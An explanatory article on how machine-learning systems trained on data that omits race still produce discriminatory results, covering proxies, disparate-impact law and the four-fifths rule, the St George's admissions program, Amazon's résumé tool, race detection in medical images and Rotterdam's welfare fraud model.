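# Racist and discriminatory outputs from machine learning trained on neutral-looking data: the cases, their causes and who noticed them

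## What neutral-looking data is, and what counts as discrimination

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Banks use such software to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Some of these systems have treated racial groups unequally or produced racist output, although the people who chose the examples saw nothing objectionable in them. Legal scholars and computer scientists have sorted the causes into a short list. There is less agreement about who tends to notice the fault, though people often say that technologists noticed before users did.

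### From past loans to a rule

Suppose a bank has kept records of eight old loans (the figures are invented).

| Borrower | Postcode area | Monthly income | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South | 1,900 | No |
| 2 | North | 2,000 | Yes |
| 3 | North | 2,200 | Yes |
| 4 | South | 2,400 | No |
| 5 | South | 2,600 | Yes |
| 6 | North | 2,800 | Yes |
| 7 | South | 3,000 | No |
| 8 | North | 3,300 | Yes |

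Postcode and income are features, the information about each case that the model may use. The last column is the label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. The eight rows make up the training data, which has no column for race.

A simple learning program tries every rule that uses one feature and one dividing line, and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the old loans. The best income rule predicts repayment for anyone earning more than 1,950. It gets six of the eight loans right but misses the defaults of borrowers 4 and 7. A postcode rule that predicts repayment in the north and default in the south gets seven right, so the program keeps it as the model. A woman from the south who earns 3,200 then applies for a loan. The model predicts that she will default, so the bank turns her down, but it lends to a northerner who earns 2,000.

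Commercial systems may combine hundreds of features and give each a weight, but the principle is the same. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning that learning differs from memorising because the program generalises from the old cases, on the assumption that new ones will resemble them.

If most of the city's Black residents live in the south and most of its white residents live in the north, the bank refuses most Black applicants and accepts most white ones, even though nobody there has entered anyone's race.

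### Why the table looked harmless

People call a dataset neutral for several reasons. It may leave out protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. It may contain no slurs. Its collectors may have gathered it routinely, without thinking about race, or taken it from a source that the whole field treats as standard. Data that fits any of these descriptions can still lead to a discriminatory result.

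Leaving out race is the most common of these grounds. Developers usually exclude it from the inputs, and according to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, claims of "race-blindness" rest on that exclusion. Amazon could make such a claim in 2016, when Bloomberg journalists mapped the neighbourhoods where it offered free same-day delivery. In many US cities, the service covered white residents at more than twice the rate of Black residents. Amazon answered that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who retell the case, add that outsiders do not know whether, or how much, the system used machine learning. They include the case because a learned system given the same task could plausibly produce the same coverage.

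Data can be prejudiced even when it contains no slurs. Staff appraisals, for example, consist mostly of numbers, but those numbers can reflect a manager's contempt. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), Solon Barocas, a researcher on the ethics of data analysis, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, that a computer cannot detect when an employer has given disabled workers lower marks than others who performed equally well. It treats the marks as accurate. Barocas and Selbst added that even when an employer appraises everyone by the same formal standard and records the results accurately, the records can mislead, because a hostile workplace may have made some people perform worse.

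Routinely collected data can also be skewed. Boston offered an app, Street Bump, that used a phone's sensors to detect potholes and sent the data to the city. The data was collected automatically and concerned road surfaces, but the researcher Kate Crawford observed that smartphone ownership was lower in poorer districts and those with many elderly residents than in richer ones, so the data reflected smartphone ownership as well as potholes.

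Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan examined the 30 contests with the largest prizes on Kaggle, a well-known platform for data-science competitions. Fourteen involved making decisions about individuals. One asked entrants to reproduce the marks that human graders had given to student essays. A student's choice of words can signal their social group, and experiments have found that some graders let this affect their marks. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan do not show that the marks in this contest were biased. They point out that competitors cannot tell from the file how the graders reached their marks, and that the program that best reproduces those marks wins.

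### Five routes to unintended discrimination

The usual list of causes comes from a law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. In it, Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued that discrimination by these systems almost always arises from the process without any programmer intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) groups the causes slightly differently, into five routes, in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe.

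Discrimination can start with the choice of label. An employer who wants a program to find good employees must first define "good" as something a computer can count, such as "rarely late". If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and bad public transport will make them late more often, and the label will put them at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider errors in the label especially serious, because a label that doesn't measure what it is meant to is certain to bias the predictions. They give the example of arrests used as a measure of crime. Health spending used as a measure of illness is another example.

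Even a sensible label depends on the judgment of whoever assigned it. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on its past decisions can learn to reject them too. In the 1980s, a British medical school trained an admissions program on its own earlier decisions, and the program reproduced the selectors' prejudices.

The third route is data collection, which can include too few or too many people from a group. Barocas and Selbst imagine a firm where many younger employees do well and a few older ones excel, but the older ones have different credentials. A program trained on the firm's data will mostly learn what good young employees have in common, because it has more examples of them. Overrepresentation can also do harm. When police concentrate on certain districts, their records include too many people from those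 districts.

The choice of features matters because a short list of facts may describe one group well and another badly. Recruiters give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so recruiters who rely on this credential can't distinguish the capable people in these groups from other applicants without it. More detail would distinguish them, but it costs money to collect, unlike the university's name, so Barocas and Selbst expect some employers to accept less accurate judgements of these groups.

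That leaves proxies, which are features that indirectly carry information about a protected attribute, as the postcode did in the loan table. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was among the best predictors. Evolv knew that distance could track race because American cities are racially segregated, so it dropped the feature. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst say they know of no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must track race before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be before an employer may use it anyway.

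In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst divided discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough" and those that are "too good". Skewed samples and prejudiced marks make a model less accurate than it could be, so the employer has a selfish reason to fix them. A proxy, however, may be perfectly accurate. It reflects a real difference in circumstances, often one that earlier discrimination produced, and better data will not remove that difference.

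A company could also discriminate this way on purpose, by finding a neutral-looking feature that tracks race and hiring on it. The two thought this less of a worry than unintentional discrimination, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a bigoted employer would gain little from such an elaborate way of hiding it.

### Treatment and impact

An unequal outcome does not by itself prove discrimination. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that there would have been no similar outcry if Amazon's delivery map had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. They ask whether a disparity does harm and whether it is justified.

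American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification; European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Disparate impact entered US employment law through the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. Congress wrote disparate impact into statute in 1991, with a defence for practices that are job related and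 consistent with business necessity.

A bank that leaves race out of its data avoids the most obvious form of disparate treatment but does nothing to prevent disparate impact. Avoiding one can conflict with avoiding the other. Cofone writes in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* that a decision-maker must ignore protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment and consider them to avoid disparate impact.

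### The four-fifths rule

US agencies check for possible disparate impact in hiring by dividing each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. This test appears in the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines (2024 edition), which four federal bodies first adopted in 1978. A result below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67, which is below the threshold. The employer would have had to hire 24% of the Black applicants to reach 0.8.

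The Guidelines allow exceptions to this rule. If each group has ten applicants and one group gets three hires while the other gets two, the ratio is also 0.67, but a single extra hire would make the groups equal, and agencies may disregard a gap based on such small numbers. With 10,000 applicants in each group, hiring rates of 30% and 25% give a ratio of 0.83, which passes. But that gap is 500 people, far too many to attribute to chance, and the Guidelines allow agencies to treat a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

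The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on hiring software, called the four-fifths figure a "rule of thumb" and applied it to selection tools that use AI, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. Programmers had also adopted a metric based on the ratio. Watkins and Chen (2024) traced its spread through software kits for testing fairness and warned of confusion between the metric and the legal terms. The warning is fair, because the ratio only measures a gap, while disparate impact in law also depends on whether the employer can justify the practice.

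The rule may not last in its present form. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make race-based decisions. The opinion does not change the statute, and people can still bring private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). By October the EEOC had sent its plan to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

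### Three measures on one table

Selection rates don't measure whether decisions were correct. To measure that, the bank could score 200 new applicants as high or low risk, lend to all of them regardless of score, and record who defaults.

| Group and score | People | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high risk | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Group A, low risk | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B, high risk | 25 | 15 | 10 |
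| Group B, low risk | 75 | 15 | 60 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. In group A, 40 of 100 people defaulted, so the base rate is 40%. In group B, it is 30%.

The false positive rate is the share of people the system flagged as high-risk among those for whom the outcome did not occur, here those who repaid. In group A, 60 people repaid and 20 of them had a high-risk score, which is 33%. In group B, 70 people repaid and 10 of them had a high-risk score, which is 14%. Among people who repaid, those in group A were more than twice as likely to have a high-risk score.

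A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. This score is calibrated, because 60% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people defaulted in both groups. A developer who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, but reliable borrowers in group A would have good reason to complain, because they are more likely than those in group B to be scored high-risk. This conflict became famous in an argument over scores for criminal defendants. If the bank lent only to low-risk applicants, it would approve 50% of group A and 75% of group B, so the ratio of approval rates would again be 0.67.

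All three measures depend on the label being correct. If the bank had recorded defaults more strictly in group A, the base rate and the other two figures would be wrong.

### Denial and insult

Some systems do harm by helping to deny people a loan, a job interview or a place in a treatment programme. This harm can be measured, because one group gets less than another. Other systems do harm by insult, attaching a degrading label to a person or a group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention programs trained on human ratings to rank people by physical attractiveness, all of which ranked lighter skin higher. Nobody need lose a job or a loan over such a ranking, and the four-fifths rule does not apply to it because the programs do not select anyone for anything.

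The same output can also cause both harms. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who searches for a candidate's name, sees an insulting advertisement that hints at a criminal record, and turns the candidate down because of it.

### Who the "users" are

In the Guidelines, the "user" of a selection test is the employer. In everyday speech, the user of an app is the person holding the phone, and in a complaint about a lending program, the word might mean the borrower. These people have different roles. A developer builds the system. An operator, such as a bank, hospital or court, uses it to act on others. An affected person is someone the system's decisions or statements are about, and she may not know the system exists. One person can have two of these roles, as when someone asks a chatbot a question and gets an answer that insults her.

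The developer, the operator and the applicant also see different things. The developer can inspect the training data and compare results across groups, if anyone thinks to do so. The operator sees scores one at a time, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that other people may already have made many of the important choices about the product. Barocas and Selbst add that an employer with packaged software often lacks the access needed to improve it. A refused applicant sees one refusal, usually without reasons, and cannot tell from it how the bank treated anyone else. So the claim that technologists noticed discrimination before users did could be true if "users" means the bank's staff but false if it means the bank's customers.

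## Learning from past human decisions: a medical school and Amazon

The bank in the loan table trained its program on repayment, which depended mostly on the borrowers. Many organisations have no record of such an outcome. A medical school that wants to automate its admissions has thousands of old application forms, each with a note of whether the staff offered an interview, and the easy choice is to use that decision as the label. The program then learns to predict whom the staff would have interviewed, rather than who will make a good doctor.

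Suppose the staff have seen 200 applicants with equally good grades, 100 with European names and 100 without, and interviewed 60 of the first group and 30 of the second (the figures are invented). A program that can use names and must answer yes or no will match the staff's decisions most often by accepting everyone with a European name and rejecting everyone else. It matches 60 + 70 = 130 of the 200 decisions, or 65%. A program that ignores names can do no better than reject all 200, which matches 40 + 70 = 110 decisions, or 55%. A developer who keeps whichever program best matches the staff's decisions will therefore keep the one that discriminates. That program also discriminates more than the staff, who interviewed 30 people without European names. If it gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, it would reproduce the staff's rates of 60% and 30%.

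Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss this kind of automation in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the second chapter of their textbook. Developers of expert systems, an older approach, tried to write down people's reasoning as explicit rules, but this failed partly because people can't always explain how they decide. Collecting people's decisions is easier because nobody has to explain them, but it also means nobody has to state a reason that a colleague might object to. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan grant that a program built this way can be more consistent than the people it copies. They worry that people may be less inclined to question the result because it looks like an objective assessment.

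### St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had 2,500 applicants a year, and the assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer, so most of the selection happened before the interview. Franglen wanted to save his colleagues work and remove inconsistencies in how they treated applicants.

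The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that later investigated the school, described Franglen's method. He watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match them, using every criterion they treated as relevant, not only academic performance (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, 2022). In 1979 the school put applicants through both the program and the human assessors. *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), reported a 90–95% correlation between the program's scores and the assessors' gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

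The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It could penalise an applicant 15 points for a non-European name, and it penalised women three points on average, IEEE Spectrum reports. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect on a colleague's screen in November 1986, he recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020). The same applicant scored 19 when entered as a white man and 37 when entered as a non-white woman. Low scores were good, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point gap equals the two penalties combined. Collier and a fellow lecturer, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission.

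The Commission published its report in February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson wrote that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) describes the 60 as non-white candidates in a single year, so it is unclear whether the figure includes white women. If these applicants had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 of the 60 would have received offers. The school had 150 places a year.

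The Commission could have served the school with a formal notice under the Race Relations Act but chose not to. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected.

Sixty applicants out of 2,000 is only 3%, so testing the program against the panel could reveal little about the discrimination. If the panel would have turned away the same 60 people, a version of the program without the penalties would have agreed with the panel on up to 60 fewer applicants, lowering its rate of agreement by up to three percentage points. Removing the discrimination would have looked like a small loss of accuracy. This comparison is rough, because a correlation is not quite the same as a share of matching decisions.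 Franglen treated the match with past decisions as a defence. IEEE Spectrum reports that when colleagues on an internal review asked about the rules on names and birthplaces, he assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system." They were right about where the bias came from, but "merely" understates the program's effect. With human screening, an applicant whom one assessor would have marked down might have had a fairer one instead. Franglen had set out to make selection more consistent, but once the program did all the screening, it consistently penalized applicants with non-European names.

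St George's often appears in histories of machine learning, and Zuiderveen Borgesius, in his Council of Europe study, calls its old admission files "training data". Strictly, the program was a forerunner, because no software searched the files for patterns. Franglen studied the decisions and entered the negative weights for women and non-white applicants by hand, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius make clear. A learning program also aims to match past decisions, but it adjusts its weights automatically. The difference matters for responsibility, because Franglen wrote the penalties and could read them, whereas a developer today can produce one without ever seeing it.

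### Why the school looked fair

St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. Lowry and Macpherson report that about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Burke and Collier compared 11 London schools in a 1986 paper, using final-year students' names and, where possible, photographs. Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, gives their figures as 6% at Guy's and St Thomas's, 12% at St George's and 14% at the Royal Free, the highest.

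The school admitted many minority students despite its discriminatory program. Younge points to clearing, the round in which British universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out. Of the school's non-white entrants, 37% came in through clearing, compared with 11% of its white entrants. The non-white students who came in this way had got the grades and entered after the ordinary selection was over.

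The make-up of a student body is therefore weak evidence of whether selection was fair. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, which can't be calculated without knowing how many people from each group applied. Nobody knew this in the 1980s, because the national form didn't record ethnicity. The Commission recommended adding a question about it, and the admissions bodies began monitoring applicants by race in 1990. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them on a form.

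They also found the school's relatively good record "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what was happening elsewhere. The percentages alone aren't enough to answer that, since fewer minority applicants may have applied to Westminster. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) provided better evidence in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*. They followed 6,901 people who had applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the name on the form. St George's had dropped its program by then, so the disadvantage did not depend on a computer doing the sifting.

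### Amazon's résumé ratings

Amazon's recruiting tool did use machine learning. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relies on five unnamed people familiar with the project. By their account, work began in 2014, and the team, based in Edinburgh, grew to about a dozen people. They built 500 models for particular job functions and locations and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men.

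By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common technical skills, such as writing particular programming languages. They favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", though only one of the five sources reported this. None of the five mentioned race.

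It is less clear what the models used as their label. If it was past acceptances, a surplus of male applicants should not by itself have led them to penalise women. The statistician Thomas Lumley made the same point about St George's in *Carefully taught* (2018), a blog post published the day after the Reuters report. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the company accepts 10% of each. Men then make up 90 of the 100 successful applicants, but women and men have the same chance, so the word "women's" does not help predict who gets in. If the company accepts only 5% of the women, the word predicts rejection and a model will learn to penalise it. On this account, Amazon's models would have penalised women because the company had accepted them at a lower rate than men.

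Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, describes another possible mechanism in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. She writes that a tool which looks for résumés resembling those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce. A male majority in that data would then be enough to produce the penalty, even if every past decision had been fair. Dastin writes only that the models learned from patterns in the résumés, which fits either explanation. Prejudiced past decisions are a plausible cause of the penalty, but the published evidence does not establish this for Amazon, whereas it does for St George's.

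Amazon tried to fix the models by making them neutral to the particular terms it had found. But the models used 50,000 terms, and others could also have tracked sex. The sources said the models might still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. Executives lost hope in the project and disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Bias was not the only reason, as the models also often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and the results came out almost at random.

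The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The company declined to comment on the technical problems. Dastin identifies no woman who lost a job because of the tool.

One of the sources said a new Amazon team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity. In a 2022 article, *Why is Amazon encouraging recruiters to resign*, the recruiting site ERE reported on a leaked memo about a later system, Automated Applicant Evaluation.

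### Whether a program is easier to catch than a panel

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) still offers a reason to prefer the program to the panel, arguing that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. Managers accused of bias may lie or not know their own reasons. In the article's hypothetical example, a property company has hired fewer women than men and explains that it cares most about work experience. If managers formed an overall impression of each applicant, a court will struggle to tell whether they thought of that explanation afterwards. If the company had used a program, experts could change an applicant's sex, rerun it and compare the results. They could also check which outcome the developers chose to predict and whether another would have served the business as well with less harm to women.

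The St George's case supports this. Collier got two scores for the same applicant within minutes, whereas nobody could have given the old panel the same form under a different name and been sure that nothing else had changed. His survey of student names with Burke had raised suspicions, but it had no figures for applicants, so it could not show how any school chose its students. IEEE Spectrum goes further, saying that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program.

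But someone has to examine the program to find the bias. The program screened every applicant for about four years with the penalties in its code. The Commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who did failed to report the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues make their argument conditional on regulation that would require organisations to store the training data and the other components of the system and open them to examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

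Amazon's tool is closer to that unregulated case. The public learned of the fault because insiders talked to a reporter, and critics of automated hiring told Dastin that candidates might never know an employer was using such a system. A learned model is also harder to inspect than Franglen's program. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. An examiner must run it, and a model with 50,000 terms has many possible inputs to test.

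A school that has measured the prejudice still has to decide what to use in its place. One option is to train the program on how well past students did instead of on whom the staff chose. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. A program that predicts college grades and is given applicants' race could learn that students of that race do better than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. A program trained to copy an admissions committee that took the letters at face value would learn to do the same. The adjustment works only if the program has each applicant's race, and discrimination law is often meant to keep race out of such decisions.

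## How a model finds race in data that leaves it out

Deleting the race column stops a model from using race directly, but the remaining columns usually still contain information about it. A postcode, a surname or a shopping habit may reveal little about a person's race on its own, but a model can combine them. Amazon's engineers had a similar problem with sex when they made their program neutral to particular words but could not rule out that other words were correlated with sex.

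Suppose a city has two groups of equal size, and a file holds ten clues about each resident's group. Each clue is right 60% of the time, and among members of the same group, one clue is no more likely to be wrong when another is. Choosing the group that most of the clues indicate, and tossing a coin when they split evenly, gives the right answer for about 73% of residents. With fifty such clues, the same method is right for about 92%.

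Clues in real files overlap, as an address and a school do, so accuracy rises more slowly than in this calculation. But many files hold hundreds of features, and some predict race with much better than 60% accuracy. No one has to ask the program to guess race. If the recorded outcome differs between groups, a combination of features that tracks race can help predict that outcome, and the program may keep the combination for that reason alone.

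Even basic hospital readings contain clues to race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to tell Black from white intensive-care patients using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They matched the two groups for age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Given one randomly chosen patient from each group, their best model could tell which was which 74% of the time (an AUC of 0.74), compared with 50% for guessing. The typical readings barely differed between the groups. Heart rates, for example, were 87 beats a minute for Black patients and 84 for white patients.

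The most useful clue came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin colour affects its readings. A model given oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate scored 0.72, but only 0.60 when the oxygen figure came instead from a line in the patient's artery. Much of the racial information therefore came from the instrument.

### When a correlated feature counts as a proxy

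A feature can correlate with race but predict an outcome for another reason. Suppose 12% of borrowers in the north of a city default and 18% in the south (the figures are invented). One explanation is that 10% of white borrowers and 20% of Black borrowers default wherever they live, and that 20% of borrowers in the north are Black, compared with 80% in the south. The postcode then predicts default only because it correlates with race. Another explanation is that a factory closed in the south, and 18% of borrowers there default whatever their race. The bank sees the same overall rates in both cases. To tell the explanations apart, it would have to compare northern and southern borrowers of the same race, which it cannot do if it has deleted race from its files.

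In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the law professors Prince and Schwarcz use the term "proxy discrimination" only when a feature is useful at least partly because it reveals the protected trait. They imagine a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for cancer-linked BRCA gene variants. Membership is probably a proxy for genetic risk, because it would stop predicting claims once the insurer knew each applicant's genes. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though African Americans bear the cost, because it would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

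Prince and Schwarcz expect removing the obvious proxies to help little. If a forbidden trait predicts the outcome, and no permitted data captures the same information more directly, a program optimized for accuracy will find less obvious proxies.

A definition by computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University leaves aside the reason a feature predicts. According to Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, a program makes proxy use of race if it contains an intermediate calculation that meets two conditions: its result is strongly associated with race, and that result causally influences the program's output. They measure the association between the result, X, and race, Z, as

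d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the output changes when a randomly chosen person's X replaces the applicant's. An analyst sets a threshold for each measure.

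Datta and colleagues illustrate the definition with a bank that serves two white and two Black neighbourhoods. The bank engages in proxy use if it refuses everyone from the Black neighbourhoods, but not if it lends in one white and one Black neighbourhood because both are suburbs, even though it could work out race from the addresses. In a third case, the bank accepts people in white neighbourhoods who show strong interest in a loan, and people in Black neighbourhoods who show little and will probably not take one up. If half of each group shows strong interest, approval rates are equal and the bank passes the four-fifths rule. It still meets the definition of proxy use, because its program calculates whether the applicant lives in a Black neighbourhood. The result of that calculation has an association of 1 with race. Its influence on the decision is 0.5 when the groups are the same size,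 because replacing it with the result for a randomly chosen person changes it half the time, and each change reverses the decision.

Someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs may miss that it is inferring race from other data. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of "using race" based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. One condition is that working out race from other inputs should count the same as reading it directly. Another is that a program whose inputs carry no information about race should never count as using it. Their method therefore inspects the program's code, which outsiders often cannot obtain.

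The definition would flag the postcode rule even if the factory closure explained every default, as long as enough of the south's residents were Black. Datta and colleagues accept this and leave people to judge whether a given proxy use is acceptable. American courts have not set a consistent standard. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, they have called location and ancestry proxies for race but have declined to treat pending criminal charges or hairstyles closely associated with Black people the same way. The article argues that no technical property makes a variable a racial proxy, so choosing one is a political decision, which programmers now often make by intuition.

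### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally assumed that a chest X-ray does not show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. When they tested the models on chest X-rays from a different source than the training images, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the group and the dataset. It was 0.81 for mammograms.

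They then looked for a simple explanation by giving models only the information that might account for the result.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

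None of the proposed explanations predicted race nearly as well as the image itself, and models also recognised race in patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Damaging the images had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, models did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with all of it. They still performed well on some filtered images that no longer looked like X-rays to the radiologists on the team. However, a model trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results.

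Gichoya and colleagues could not find the cause. They doubted that it was how hospitals take the images, because the models also worked within a single hospital and with a single type of equipment. Later research gives more weight to how the images are taken. *RadDiff* (2026), which used software to describe differences between sets of X-rays, concluded that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race much less accurately and relied on known differences between the patient groups.

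Researchers trained these models to identify race. It matters more whether a model trained to diagnose disease also learns it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined CheXzero, which had learned from X-rays without explicit information about race. Without changing the model, they trained a simple classifier to predict race from its internal numbers. The classifier identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three radiologists with over ten years' experience did only marginally better than chance on the same 480 images. CheXzero also missed disease more often in Black patients than in white patients, and on a separate set of 666 images this gap was larger than the radiologists' gap.

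A model can contain information about race without using it, so recognising race may not be why it misses disease. MIT News (2024) reported that the models that predicted demographics most accurately also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance, which gives some support to a link. However, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites studies by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which gaps between racial groups tended to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and disease. Diagnostic models for a single disease also carried about as much racial information as a model trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

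Sutariya and Petersen tested whether trimming X-rays would make race harder to predict. In their own diagnostic model, the AUC for race was only about 0.64. Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs made no difference on images from the dataset used for training. On images from another source, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and left diagnostic performance almost unchanged. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.74 to 0.70. Models can clearly detect race in X-rays, but how much their diagnoses depend on it remains unsettled.

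### Rotterdam's welfare model

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an examination of the model in 2023, and Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the findings in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The reporters had obtained the model and the data behind it. The city had disclosed the data by accident, without names or the fraud labels.

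The model was trained on past investigations labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". It used 315 features, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships and caseworkers' remarks on appearance, to give each recipient a score between 0 and 1. In an average year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers, and some of them lost their benefits over small errors.

About 20 features concerned language, including the language a person spoke and whether they had passed the Dutch test required of recipients. Braun and colleagues considered these the strongest proxies for ethnicity in the model. To measure their effect, they made two copies of the data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, and left everything else unchanged. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people in the copy with poor Dutch. Turkish speakers, however, were under-represented among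 people with high scores, so the model did not penalise every foreign language.

Young people, women, parents and people with money troubles also tended to rank high. Age mattered most, although the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The effects of these characteristics added up. When Braun and colleagues gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother, the model flagged over five times as many people as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

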